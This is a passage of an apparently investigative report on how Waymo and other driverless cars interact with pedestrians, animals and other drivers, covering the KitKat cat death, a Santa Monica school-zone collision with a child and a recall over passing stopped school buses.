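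A simple rule could produce this stand-off, although the videos cannot confirm it. The software may let the car go when the other vehicle appears to be staying put, and stop it when the other vehicle moves. If the human driver follows much the same rule, both will start after the same pause and both will brake on noticing the other. Human drivers also get stuck this way, but one of them usually ends it with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

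### Virtual bargaining on a narrow street

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people usually avoid the muddle through what he calls virtual bargaining. When two people have to coordinate, each tends to do what both would have agreed to if they could have talked. They don't need to talk if the agreement they would reach is obvious to both.

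Suppose two cars meet nose to nose on a street where parked cars have left room for only one vehicle. Car A has a space to pull into 6 metres behind it, and the nearest space behind car B is 40 metres back. The table shows how far each driver has to reverse, in metres.

| | B stays | B reverses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | Nobody gets through | A 0, B 40 |
| A reverses | A 6, B 0 | A 6, B 40, and they must still decide who goes |

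In ordinary game theory, this situation has two stable outcomes. Either A reverses and B stays, or B reverses and A stays. In both, neither driver can do better by changing course alone. Each would prefer the other to reverse, and because both outcomes are stable, the drivers can't use stability to choose between them.

A bargain between them would favour A reversing. One standard method, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Say that a deadlock is as bad for each driver as reversing 60 metres. If A reverses, A gains 54 and B gains 60, which gives 3,240. If B reverses, A gains 60 and B gains 20, which gives 1,200. Real drivers settle this without calculating. They glance at the parked cars, A starts to reverse, and B stays where it is.

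Which driver should reverse depends on the scene. If a lorry has pulled up behind A, reversing is much harder for A, so B should probably reverse instead. Chater adds that a tank would win the negotiation whatever the layout. Each driver also needs some idea of what the other can see, because B will wait for A to reverse only if B knows about the space behind A.

If an ADS is driving car A and responds to the blocked street by stopping, B's driver cannot tell whether it is refusing to move, waiting for B to go, or stuck. Eventually B's driver begins the long reverse. If the ADS then starts to reverse as well, both cars have gone back and neither has got through, which is the bottom-right outcome in the table. The family at the kerb had a similar problem, because the car changed its behaviour just after they had adjusted to it.

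Chater's article relies on everyday examples and does not test the theory on drivers. He doubted that the algorithms of the time could manage such negotiations, and suggested giving automated cars their own roads and lanes. That proposal, made not long after the Tempe crash, has dated badly. By December 2025 Waymo had counted 100 million driverless miles on ordinary streets in five American cities. The cars evidently get through most of their encounters, though not always smoothly.

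### Whether newer cars yield differently

Brown has since filmed self-driving systems in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes similar trouble at four-way stops. The cars pull up, take a very long time to decide, sometimes start at the same time as another car, and stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed automated shuttle buses from on board, says human interaction has no "time-out mode", because a vehicle that stops to show uncertainty can create a new problem for everyone around it.

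In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders called robotaxis overly cautious and said that other drivers cut in front of the cars. They also complained that the cars often braked hard and had difficulty reading the intentions of pedestrians and other drivers. One rider said that drivers in Wuhan, China, won't necessarily yield.

The pattern also appears with cleaning robots, which Brown and colleagues spent six hours filming at a large European airport. When the robots stopped suddenly, people nearby stopped too, unsure whether to walk on or wait.

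Waymo has deliberately changed how its cars behave. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), senior product manager Chris Ludwick says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". The cars used to wait if another vehicle reached a stop sign at the same time, but Bindley describes one that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it, without waiting its turn. A pedestrian told her that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front.

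Ludwick's reason is that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a car that never crosses a double yellow line will wait behind a stopped delivery truck until the truck leaves. Waymo's cars now go around such trucks.

At least some newer cars yield differently, but it is hard to say whether they yield better. The slow cars Brown described and the quick ones Bindley described may reflect different dates, companies or junctions, and neither account includes a count. The timing could also change without the cars understanding people any better. The car that accelerated behind the pedestrian needed to detect only that its path was clear.

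### What selected clips cannot show

These videos cannot show how often such encounters happen, because people upload the rides on which something interesting occurred, and researchers looking for trouble then select the most revealing moments. A fleet that has to work out who goes first 100,000 times a day would produce 10 awkward encounters a day if one in 10,000 went wrong, and 1,000 a day if one in 100 did. Either rate could easily supply 70 videos, and the clips might look alike.

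Brown writes that the cars in his recordings most often responded to unusual situations by halting, which is a fair description of the footage. But his method cannot measure whether misunderstandings of human intent make basic problems "much more" common, as he also claims. The companies bear some responsibility for this gap in the evidence. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* reports that Brown complained that test results were proprietary in an earlier study of 93 online videos, most of them of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

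Continuous recording would be a better basis for a count because it includes uneventful encounters as well as bad ones. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), researchers followed driverless taxis around Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler in a helicopter at 500 feet, filming continuously. From that height, though, a camera would probably miss a nod or a small wave, which the close-up clips can show.

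### KitKat under a stopped Waymo

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo killed a cat called KitKat outside Randa's Market, the shop where he lived in San Francisco's Mission District. The car had stopped to pick up passengers shortly before midnight. Waymo said in its first statement that a nearby cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat*, 2025).

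In December, the shop's owner released footage from the security camera above the door. According to Mission Local (2025), KitKat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left. A woman crouched by that tyre and tried to get him out. She backed away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drove off over the rear half of his body as he moved towards the sidewalk.

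The woman was Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat outside a nearby bar 20 minutes earlier. She told The New York Times (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025) that she hadn't known whether to hit one of the car's cameras or scream, and that it was disorienting when the car pulled away with her so close.

Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the car's video matched the sequence of events in the shop's footage. She said the company had left Brigman out of its first statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame for the cat's retreat to the back of the car. That may explain the omission, but it does not explain why Waymo described a cat that had been under a stationary car for 25 seconds as darting under a moving one. Waymo did not respond to Mission Local's request to see the onboard video.

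Barna also confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, and pointed out that human drivers can't see under their cars either. But a driver might have noticed KitKat before he went under the car, since two witnesses told Mission Local that he first sat in front of it for five to eight seconds. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks a driver would probably have seen this and understood that the cat was still there. That depends on where KitKat sat, since the bonnet hides anything small and close to the bumper, and on whether the driver was watching the road or a phone while waiting for the passengers.

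Brigman hurried up to the car and crouched by the front wheel, a much more obvious cue that a human driver would probably have noticed. She could also have shouted to a driver or knocked on the window. She believes a human driver would have stopped to ask whether everything was all right.

The car almost certainly detected her and was evidently trying to avoid hitting her, since by Barna's account it pulled away once she had moved out of its path. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well and can interpret a police officer's hand signals. He thought the car probably couldn't infer that a person crouching and looking under it might indicate a problem. If he is right, the system detected the cue but misinterpreted it. A human driver could also have misread the end of the scene, because a person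 who looks under a car and then steps back may be indicating that it is safe to go, but a driver in doubt can lower the window and ask.

Cummings blames a lack of memory, saying that automated vehicles immediately forget whatever goes underneath them. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. Cummings's point is more convincing if it is about losing that record when a person or animal disappears beneath the car. Cruise's software lost its record of the pedestrian, but Waymo's statements about KitKat do not make clear whether its software ever had a record of the cat. Cummings told Mission Local that the cat's death was "100 percent foreseeable" and that Waymo had not learned enough from the Cruise crash.

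Brigman, who describes herself as a big supporter of Waymo, wants sensors under the cars and a way for people outside to communicate with them. An underbody sensor might have detected KitKat, but it would not help a bystander warn a car about something else. Passengers can reach a human by pressing a button, but the only official option for someone on the street was to scan a QR code on the car and open a web page with contact details, which is little help when the car is about to move.

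### Human mistakes and the case for caution

Human drivers kill hundreds of animals and dozens of people in San Francisco every year, The New York Times notes, so one cat killed by a Waymo is no evidence that the company's cars are worse than people at avoiding animals. A proper comparison would need to count how many animals each kills per mile, but many drivers never report hitting a cat or even notice it.

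People also ignore or misread each other's signals. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him in one week at a marked crosswalk near his home. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that many human drivers in his video sped through the crosswalk too.

There is also a good argument for accepting some hesitation. Waymo (2023) defended slowing or stopping in novel situations where that is the safest course, and an 11-second delay is far better than hitting a child. But hesitation can also be risky. Koopman suggested to Communications of the ACM that other drivers had so often hit self-driving cars from behind because the cars did not behave as people expected.

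The family at the kerb were in danger only when the car started again. They would have been safe if it had stayed still until they had crossed, or if it had driven on when they waved, which would have been quicker. A longer wait would probably have helped KitKat. Bindley lists his death among her examples of the new assertiveness, but the footage cannot show whether the older software would have waited longer once Brigman had stepped back.

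Waymo also can't just program its cars to stay put whenever someone is close by. KQED reports that two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and demanded a passenger's phone number while the car remained stuck with her inside. Always waiting would have been right in Brigman's case, but it would also have made it easier for those men to harass the passenger.

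## School drop-off in Santa Monica: a child from between stopped cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road through a gap in a line of stopped traffic. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Unlike in KitKat's case, where the warning was a person in plain view, the danger here was out of sight, as it is when a ball rolls out from between parked cars.

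The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision from footage recorded by a school surveillance camera and the Waymo's cameras. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo had just let a passenger out on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. The car, now empty, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles in the opposite lane were queuing for the junction it had just left. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went towards the front of the vehicle, then crossed quickly between it and the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was passing the queue from front to back, so the Suburban, a large SUV, stood between it and the gap.

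The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit the girl near its right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. The Waymo responded to the impact much better than the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, which pulled over before its remote staff could help.

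The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph. The car had left an adjacent 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. Both were school zones.

Accounts differ on the vehicle that hid the girl. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation PE26001 five days after the crash, describes a double-parked SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) calls it "a tall SUV". However, Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes the company's post as "double-parked SUV". Waymo's crash report, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions vehicles stopped in the opposing lane. The NTSB's description of a queue is the best supported because it comes from video.

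A driver has more reason to expect a door to open on a double-parked car outside a school, which is probably letting someone out, than on a car queued at a stop sign, which is usually waiting to drive on. On a school morning, though, a parent stuck fifth in the queue may well tell a child to get out and walk.

### What there was to notice

The table lists the cues that the two agencies and Waymo describe, with what an experienced driver might infer from each.

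| Cue | What it suggests about hidden children |
|---|---|
| The car had just dropped a passenger at the school | The school is close, and other cars are probably dropping people off too |
| It was about 8:30 on a Friday morning | Children are arriving, and some are late and in a hurry |
| A 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet back | Children are likely on this street, including beyond the sign |
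| Five cars were queuing towards the school | A child may get out before the car reaches the front |
| One of them was a Suburban | It is tall enough to hide a nine-year-old in the gap behind it |
| Other children and a crossing guard were nearby | Children are on foot here, and some may cross away from the guard |
| Several vehicles were double-parked, according to NHTSA | Doors may open and children may step into the road |

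Together, these cues make a child in that gap much more likely than on the same street at noon on a Sunday, though none of them proves that one was there. Police told local reporters that the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for deciding who was at fault, but it does little to make her crossing less foreseeable, since schools post guards partly because children don't always cross carefully.

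The car had access to most of this information. It had made the drop-off, it had a clock and a map, and the queue was in full view. Waymo has not publicly explained what the software inferred from this.

The car may have been going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone out of caution, or because it was speeding up after leaving the slower zone. Braking hard from 17 to 6 mph takes about 12 feet, so the car must have been going 17 mph no more than about 28 feet past the boundary. Speeding up from 15 mph at the boundary to 17 mph by that point would have taken only gentle acceleration, about 0.75 metres per second squared. The car might also have been going faster than 15 mph inside the slower zone. The NTSB gives no speed for that stretch. NHTSA has said it will examine how Waymo's cars keep to posted limits around schools.

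### Planning for people the car cannot detect

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes how planners commonly account for hidden road users by placing "phantom" ones just beyond the car's field of view and working out everywhere they could go. The software first marks the parts of the street its sensors cannot reach. It then puts an imaginary pedestrian with a set top speed at the edge of each blocked area. The region that pedestrian could reach grows over time, and the planner looks for a path and speed that would let the car stop or pass before that region covers its lane.

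A simplified version shows how much depends on the imaginary pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view at a sideways distance w from the car's path and moves towards it at speed u. The pedestrian reaches the path after w / u seconds. In the worst case for a frontal collision, the car would arrive at the same spot at the same moment, so it is v × w / u away when the pedestrian appears. Setting the stopping distance, v × t + v² / 2a, equal to that distance gives the highest safe speed:

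v = 2a × (w / u − t)

The next table assumes braking of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements in Santa Monica.

| Imaginary pedestrian | Distance from the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.4 metres per second | 1.5 metres | 27 mph |
| Running at 3 metres per second | 1.5 metres | 9 mph |
| Running at 3 metres per second | 2.5 metres | 20 mph |

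The car can pass at the 25 mph limit if it plans for a walking adult, but if it plans for a running child, it has to slow to about 9 mph or move a metre further away. If the delay is 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, no speed is safe for a running child at 1.5 metres. The formula cannot determine which pedestrian to plan for, but the cues in the first table would help. For example, a queue outside a school at 8:30 is a reason to plan for a running child.

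Simulations suggest that the method works when its assumptions fit. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian walks out from between two parked cars. A planner that kept track of blocked areas had already cut its speed by 65% when the pedestrian came into view 6.5 metres away. A planner without this ability was still at its original speed when it detected the pedestrian at 5 metres. It swerved to avoid the person, without accounting for anyone else who might have been hidden. The simulated pedestrian walked slowly, at 0.84 metres per second, which was also the maximum speed the planner assumed. A child crossing at what the NTSB calls "a rapid pace" would be a harder test.

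Allowing for road users who might be hidden from view slows the car down. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a method that lowers the car's speed limit according to the risk they pose. In simulations, the car took 1.48 times as long to get through an intersection as it did without this allowance, while the average collision rate fell to as little as a sixth. Most people would accept that delay outside a school, but probably not on every street with parked cars.

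Worst-case assumptions can make a car drive far too defensively. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* quotes the driving-technology company Mobileye's calculation that, if a pedestrian might sprint out at the limit of human ability, a car should go slower than 1 metre per second even when it is 5 metres to the side of the parked cars. When the paper adds slow reactions and black ice, its simulated car has to slow to well below half the speed limit 50 metres before it reaches the parked vehicle. As it passes, it has to go slower than 0.01 metres per second, which means taking more than eight minutes to cover 5 metres.

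Some of this slowness comes from planning as if the car will learn nothing more on the way. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner whose plans branch according to what the car may observe next. The car can continue if the gap turns out to be empty, and if someone is there, it follows a branch on which it can still avoid them. Nyberg and colleagues report that keeping a safe way out at every point guarantees collision avoidance with less excess caution. They demonstrated this in simulation, and the guarantee depends on the planner's assumptions about how fast a hidden person moves.

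In Santa Monica, slowing from 17 mph to 12 mph beside the stopped cars would have delayed the self-driving car by about two seconds. A queue of five cars is perhaps 35 metres long, which takes 4.6 seconds to pass at 17 mph and 6.5 seconds at 12 mph. The self-driving car was empty, so slowing down would not have delayed any passengers.

### How much slower the car needed to go

Waymo says that braking cut the car's speed from approximately 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. These figures give a rough estimate of the speed from which the car could have stopped in time. Braking with deceleration a over a distance d reduces the square of a car's speed by 2ad, which in this case was at least 17² − 6², or 253 mph². If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl from a starting speed of √253 mph, or about 16 mph, or less.

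| Speed when braking began | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | Just under 2 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops about a foot short |

The estimate in the first row supports the car's defenders: a driver doing the legal 25 mph with the Waymo's reactions would have hit the girl at more than three times the Waymo's speed at impact. Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit while many people in school zones don't, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. But the last row shows that the car would have stopped before hitting her if it had been traveling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied only 40 feet earlier.

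The estimate assumes that both cars start braking at the same point and on equally good road surfaces. It leaves out the delay before the brakes act, during which a slower car also covers less ground. Including a half-second delay would raise the threshold slightly, to 16.3 mph. Rounding in Waymo's figures could move the threshold by about half a mile per hour either way. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph figure but has not published an impact speed, so the 6 mph figure is Waymo's own.

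It also assumes that the car is at the same point when the girl comes into view. But she would have run out at the same moment whatever the Waymo was doing, and a car that had driven more slowly along the queue would have been further back, with more room to stop. It might not have needed to stop at all. The right side of the Waymo's front hit her when she had already crossed most of the car's width, so another fraction of a second might have let her get clear.

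### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo said in its post that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It called the difference between that speed and its car's a demonstration of "the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its name for its ADS.

KQED's copy of that sentence keeps Waymo's link to a post introducing two papers on comparing its cars with human drivers (Waymo, 2022). The papers use a model called NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired and has eyes on the conflict, and so is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the model as an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

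To use the model, engineers take a conflict that the Waymo entered, meaning a situation that needs urgent braking or steering to avoid a crash, and replace the Waymo with the simulated driver at the same place and speed. The simulated driver's response time depends on surprise, which is how far another road user departs from what a driver would expect. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the response time rises linearly with the "ramp-up time", roughly how long the evidence of danger takes to build up. A child running out gives a short ramp-up, so the simulated driver responds quickly. Waymo fits the line to data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and can shift it to represent quicker or slower drivers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes how the simulated driver,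 after responding, brakes steadily harder up to a maximum. It can also steer. The simulation then gives the speed of any impact.

Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's system with the NIEON model in simulations of 16 conflicts, reconstructed from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%. NIEON prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. The model is therefore a demanding standard for emergency reactions, and it's quite plausible that the car in Santa Monica reacted faster than a person would have.

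That advantage can be estimated too. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. If both braked equally hard, the simulated driver started braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. Outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure, because Waymo's post does not give the simulation's settings and, as The Robot Report points out, the company has not released a video of the incident.

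### The speed before she appeared

The main objection is to the words "in this same situation". The simulated driver approaches the gap at 17 mph because the Waymo did. Scanlon and colleagues write that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test, so that the comparison covers only emergency reactions. They classify everything a driver does to stay out of conflicts separately, as "conflict avoidance", which includes "managing occlusions" (dealing with blocked views). They add that the most effective drivers anticipate how a collision might arise. The model therefore leaves out hazard anticipation by design, a limit that Waymo's post about Santa Monica does not mention.

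In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the child was visible. He does not consider it an "exotic, unexpected event" for a child to step out from among stopped vehicles at drop-off time. He also objects to Waymo's statement that she entered the road "suddenly", since almost any pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV would appear suddenly. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

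Koopman contrasts his careful driver with a robot that drives at the posted limit until a collision is imminent. That doesn't quite describe this car, which was going 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. The disagreement is about whether that was slow enough. A person 0.3 seconds slower to brake than the Waymo would have had to approach at about 12 or 13 mph to stop in time, or at about 14 mph to hit the girl no harder than the Waymo did. This again assumes equal braking and a delay of up to half a second for the Waymo. Neither speed seems extreme beside a line of cars outside a school, just past a 15 mph zone.

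Many drivers would not have slowed that much, since people often failed to look for hidden pedestrians in the simulator study by Pradhan and colleagues. Waymo's comparison may be fair to an ordinary attentive driver, but it does not show that the car did better than a careful one. This report later discusses what the law expects of a careful driver, which is a separate question, along with crash rates.

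Koopman also told Axios that such a driver might have taken another route. A robotaxi could do something similar by declining drop-offs outside schools at busy times, and he thinks Waymo had particular reason to consider this while its cars were under investigation for passing stopped school buses. Passengers would then have to walk further, which matters if they are children. Avoiding 24th Street after the drop-off would have been easier because the car was empty.

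In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, short for Reference Driver, a new model that it presents as a "careful, competent" benchmark. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* explains that ReD simulates how a driver updates beliefs as a situation develops and copes with uncertainty about what others intend. Such a model could in principle slow down for a blocked view. But Waymo describes it as a benchmark for collision avoidance, and if engineers start the simulation at the Waymo car's speed just before the child appears, ReD will have no more chance to slow down beforehand than NIEON had. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the work in *Nature Communications*. Four of the seven authors worked for Waymo, and the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision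 avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that the company also funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology.

### What the investigators have and have not found

The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026, labelled it preliminary and subject to change, and had not replaced it by September 2026. The account assigns no cause and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) says that the federal report "concludes" the robotaxi did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's page contains no such conclusion. The article also says the investigators determined that heavy braking significantly reduced the car's speed, whereas the NTSB says only that the car braked and hit the girl.

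NHTSA is examining context more directly, by investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers Waymo's fifth-generation system, on an estimated 3,067 vehicles. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

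NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that could show whether the software missed the cues, misinterpreted them or gave them too little weight. It requested video from the 30 seconds before contact, synchronized with the car's planned paths and its predictions of how other road users would move, and an explanation of the decisions that led to the collision. It also asked how the cars recognize school zones, children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but leaves out the answers.

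## Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

The rules for passing a school bus are far more specific than those for the stopped cars in Santa Monica, where no traffic rule required the Waymo to drive slower than 25 mph. An American school bus that stops to load or unload children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, an octagonal sign on the driver's side. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median. The lights and sign warn drivers, so they don't have to infer that a child may be hidden in front of the bus.

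By the end of January 2026, school districts in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, had recorded more than 30 cases of Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo says none involved a collision.

### From one video to a recall

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away past its entire left side. It passed near children who were getting off. It also passed the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk where the bus driver can see them.

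The local television station WXIA-TV aired video that month of a Waymo driving around a school bus, Michigan Public reported. NHTSA opened an investigation based on this single case, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to check footage from the cameras on its buses. An assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, but the cameras had recorded a series of them. All 519 district buses carry these cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's reports depend on someone seeing a violation as it happens, so the difference between the two cities' totals may partly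 reflect Austin's cameras.

The table gives the main counts in order. The dates of Austin's first 19 violations come from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the March case comes from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

| Date | Event | Count at that point |
|---|---|---|
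| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta | 1 |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation | 1 |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a software update | None published that day |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's district demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus times | 19 in Austin, from 19 August to 14 November |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 12 citations that Waymo ties to the defect |
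| 14 January 2026 | Austin's district reports further violations | 24 in Austin |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens its investigation | 23 or 24 in Austin, depending on the report |
| 29 January 2026 | Education Week publishes Atlanta's figure | 9 in Atlanta since May 2025 |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin | No new total published |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked | Total confidential |

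Waymo told the Austin district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter as quoted by Government Technology. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

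Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop operating at those times and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall.

The cars in the district's five cases may not have received the update yet, because Waymo was still installing it in stages until 17 November and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November. That makes these cases weaker evidence against the update than the later ones. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed. In one of the later cases, on 19 December, a Waymo moved through an opposing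 lane while a child was preparing to cross the street to the bus.

### Why a car stopped and then drove on

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how two reasonable rules produced a dangerous result. One rule had the car stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The other had the car avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The second rule is useful when, for example, a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out.

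Both rules had been in the software for some time without producing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. The failure then went through these steps:

1. The car detected the bus and its signals, and slowed or stopped.
2. While it was waiting, the new prediction method led the system to conclude that the car might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
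3. The rule about not impeding priority vehicles called for the car to move.
4. The planner gave that rule more weight than the duty to wait, and the car drove on with the signals still active.

A school bus that is loading children isn't about to move, so no one needs to get out of its way. The defect was a functional insufficiency. The system detected the cue but misinterpreted what the bus was doing, and the planner gave more weight to that mistaken conclusion than to a correct one.

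The software recall changed the last step so that the ADS no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Changing this step makes sense because the car will now wait even if the prediction is wrong again. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether it also corrected the prediction.

The defect explains only some of the violations, so there must have been at least one other cause. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and dates the first known event to 22 September. But Austin's cameras recorded violations from the first week of school in August, and Atlanta's count goes back to May, before the faulty release existed. The defect also affected only cars that were stopping or had stopped, but the videos described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this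 year, videos show* include some Waymos that did not stop at all. The update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but the filing doesn't describe them.

### How long the duty to wait lasts

Hafezizadeh said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. At a stop sign on a post, a driver stops, checks for traffic and goes when the way is clear. The sign on a school bus has the same shape and colour, but drivers must stay stopped until the signals turn off or the bus moves away. Driving on sooner is illegal even if the road looks empty. The next child may still be on the bus or hidden in front of it.

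A car needs only a few good camera images to recognise the bus, but to wait correctly, its software has to keep track of why the car stopped and continue checking lights that are dark for part of every flash. If a passing truck blocks the view, the software must not treat the hidden lights as switched off. It also must not let another rule end the wait early, as the recalled software did.

Hafezizadeh's comparison describes what the cars did, but Waymo's account suggests a different reason for it, at least in the 12 cases. Footage from the bus doesn't show which reason applies. If the software treats the stop arm like an ordinary stop sign, it needs to be trained on what the arm means. But if the car moves because the software classifies it as blocking the bus, the software already has the right rule and overrides it too easily.

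Waymo's cars also appear to have had trouble recognising the signals even after the update. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". A month later, one of its cars had to check with a person whether a bus's signals were on.

### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

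That case is the best documented of the Austin violations, because the bus had several cameras and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the order of events. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

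An oncoming Waymo, empty and in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind the Waymo followed.

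The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, and people were driving the other five. At first it did better than those drivers, because it stopped and waited while four of them went by.

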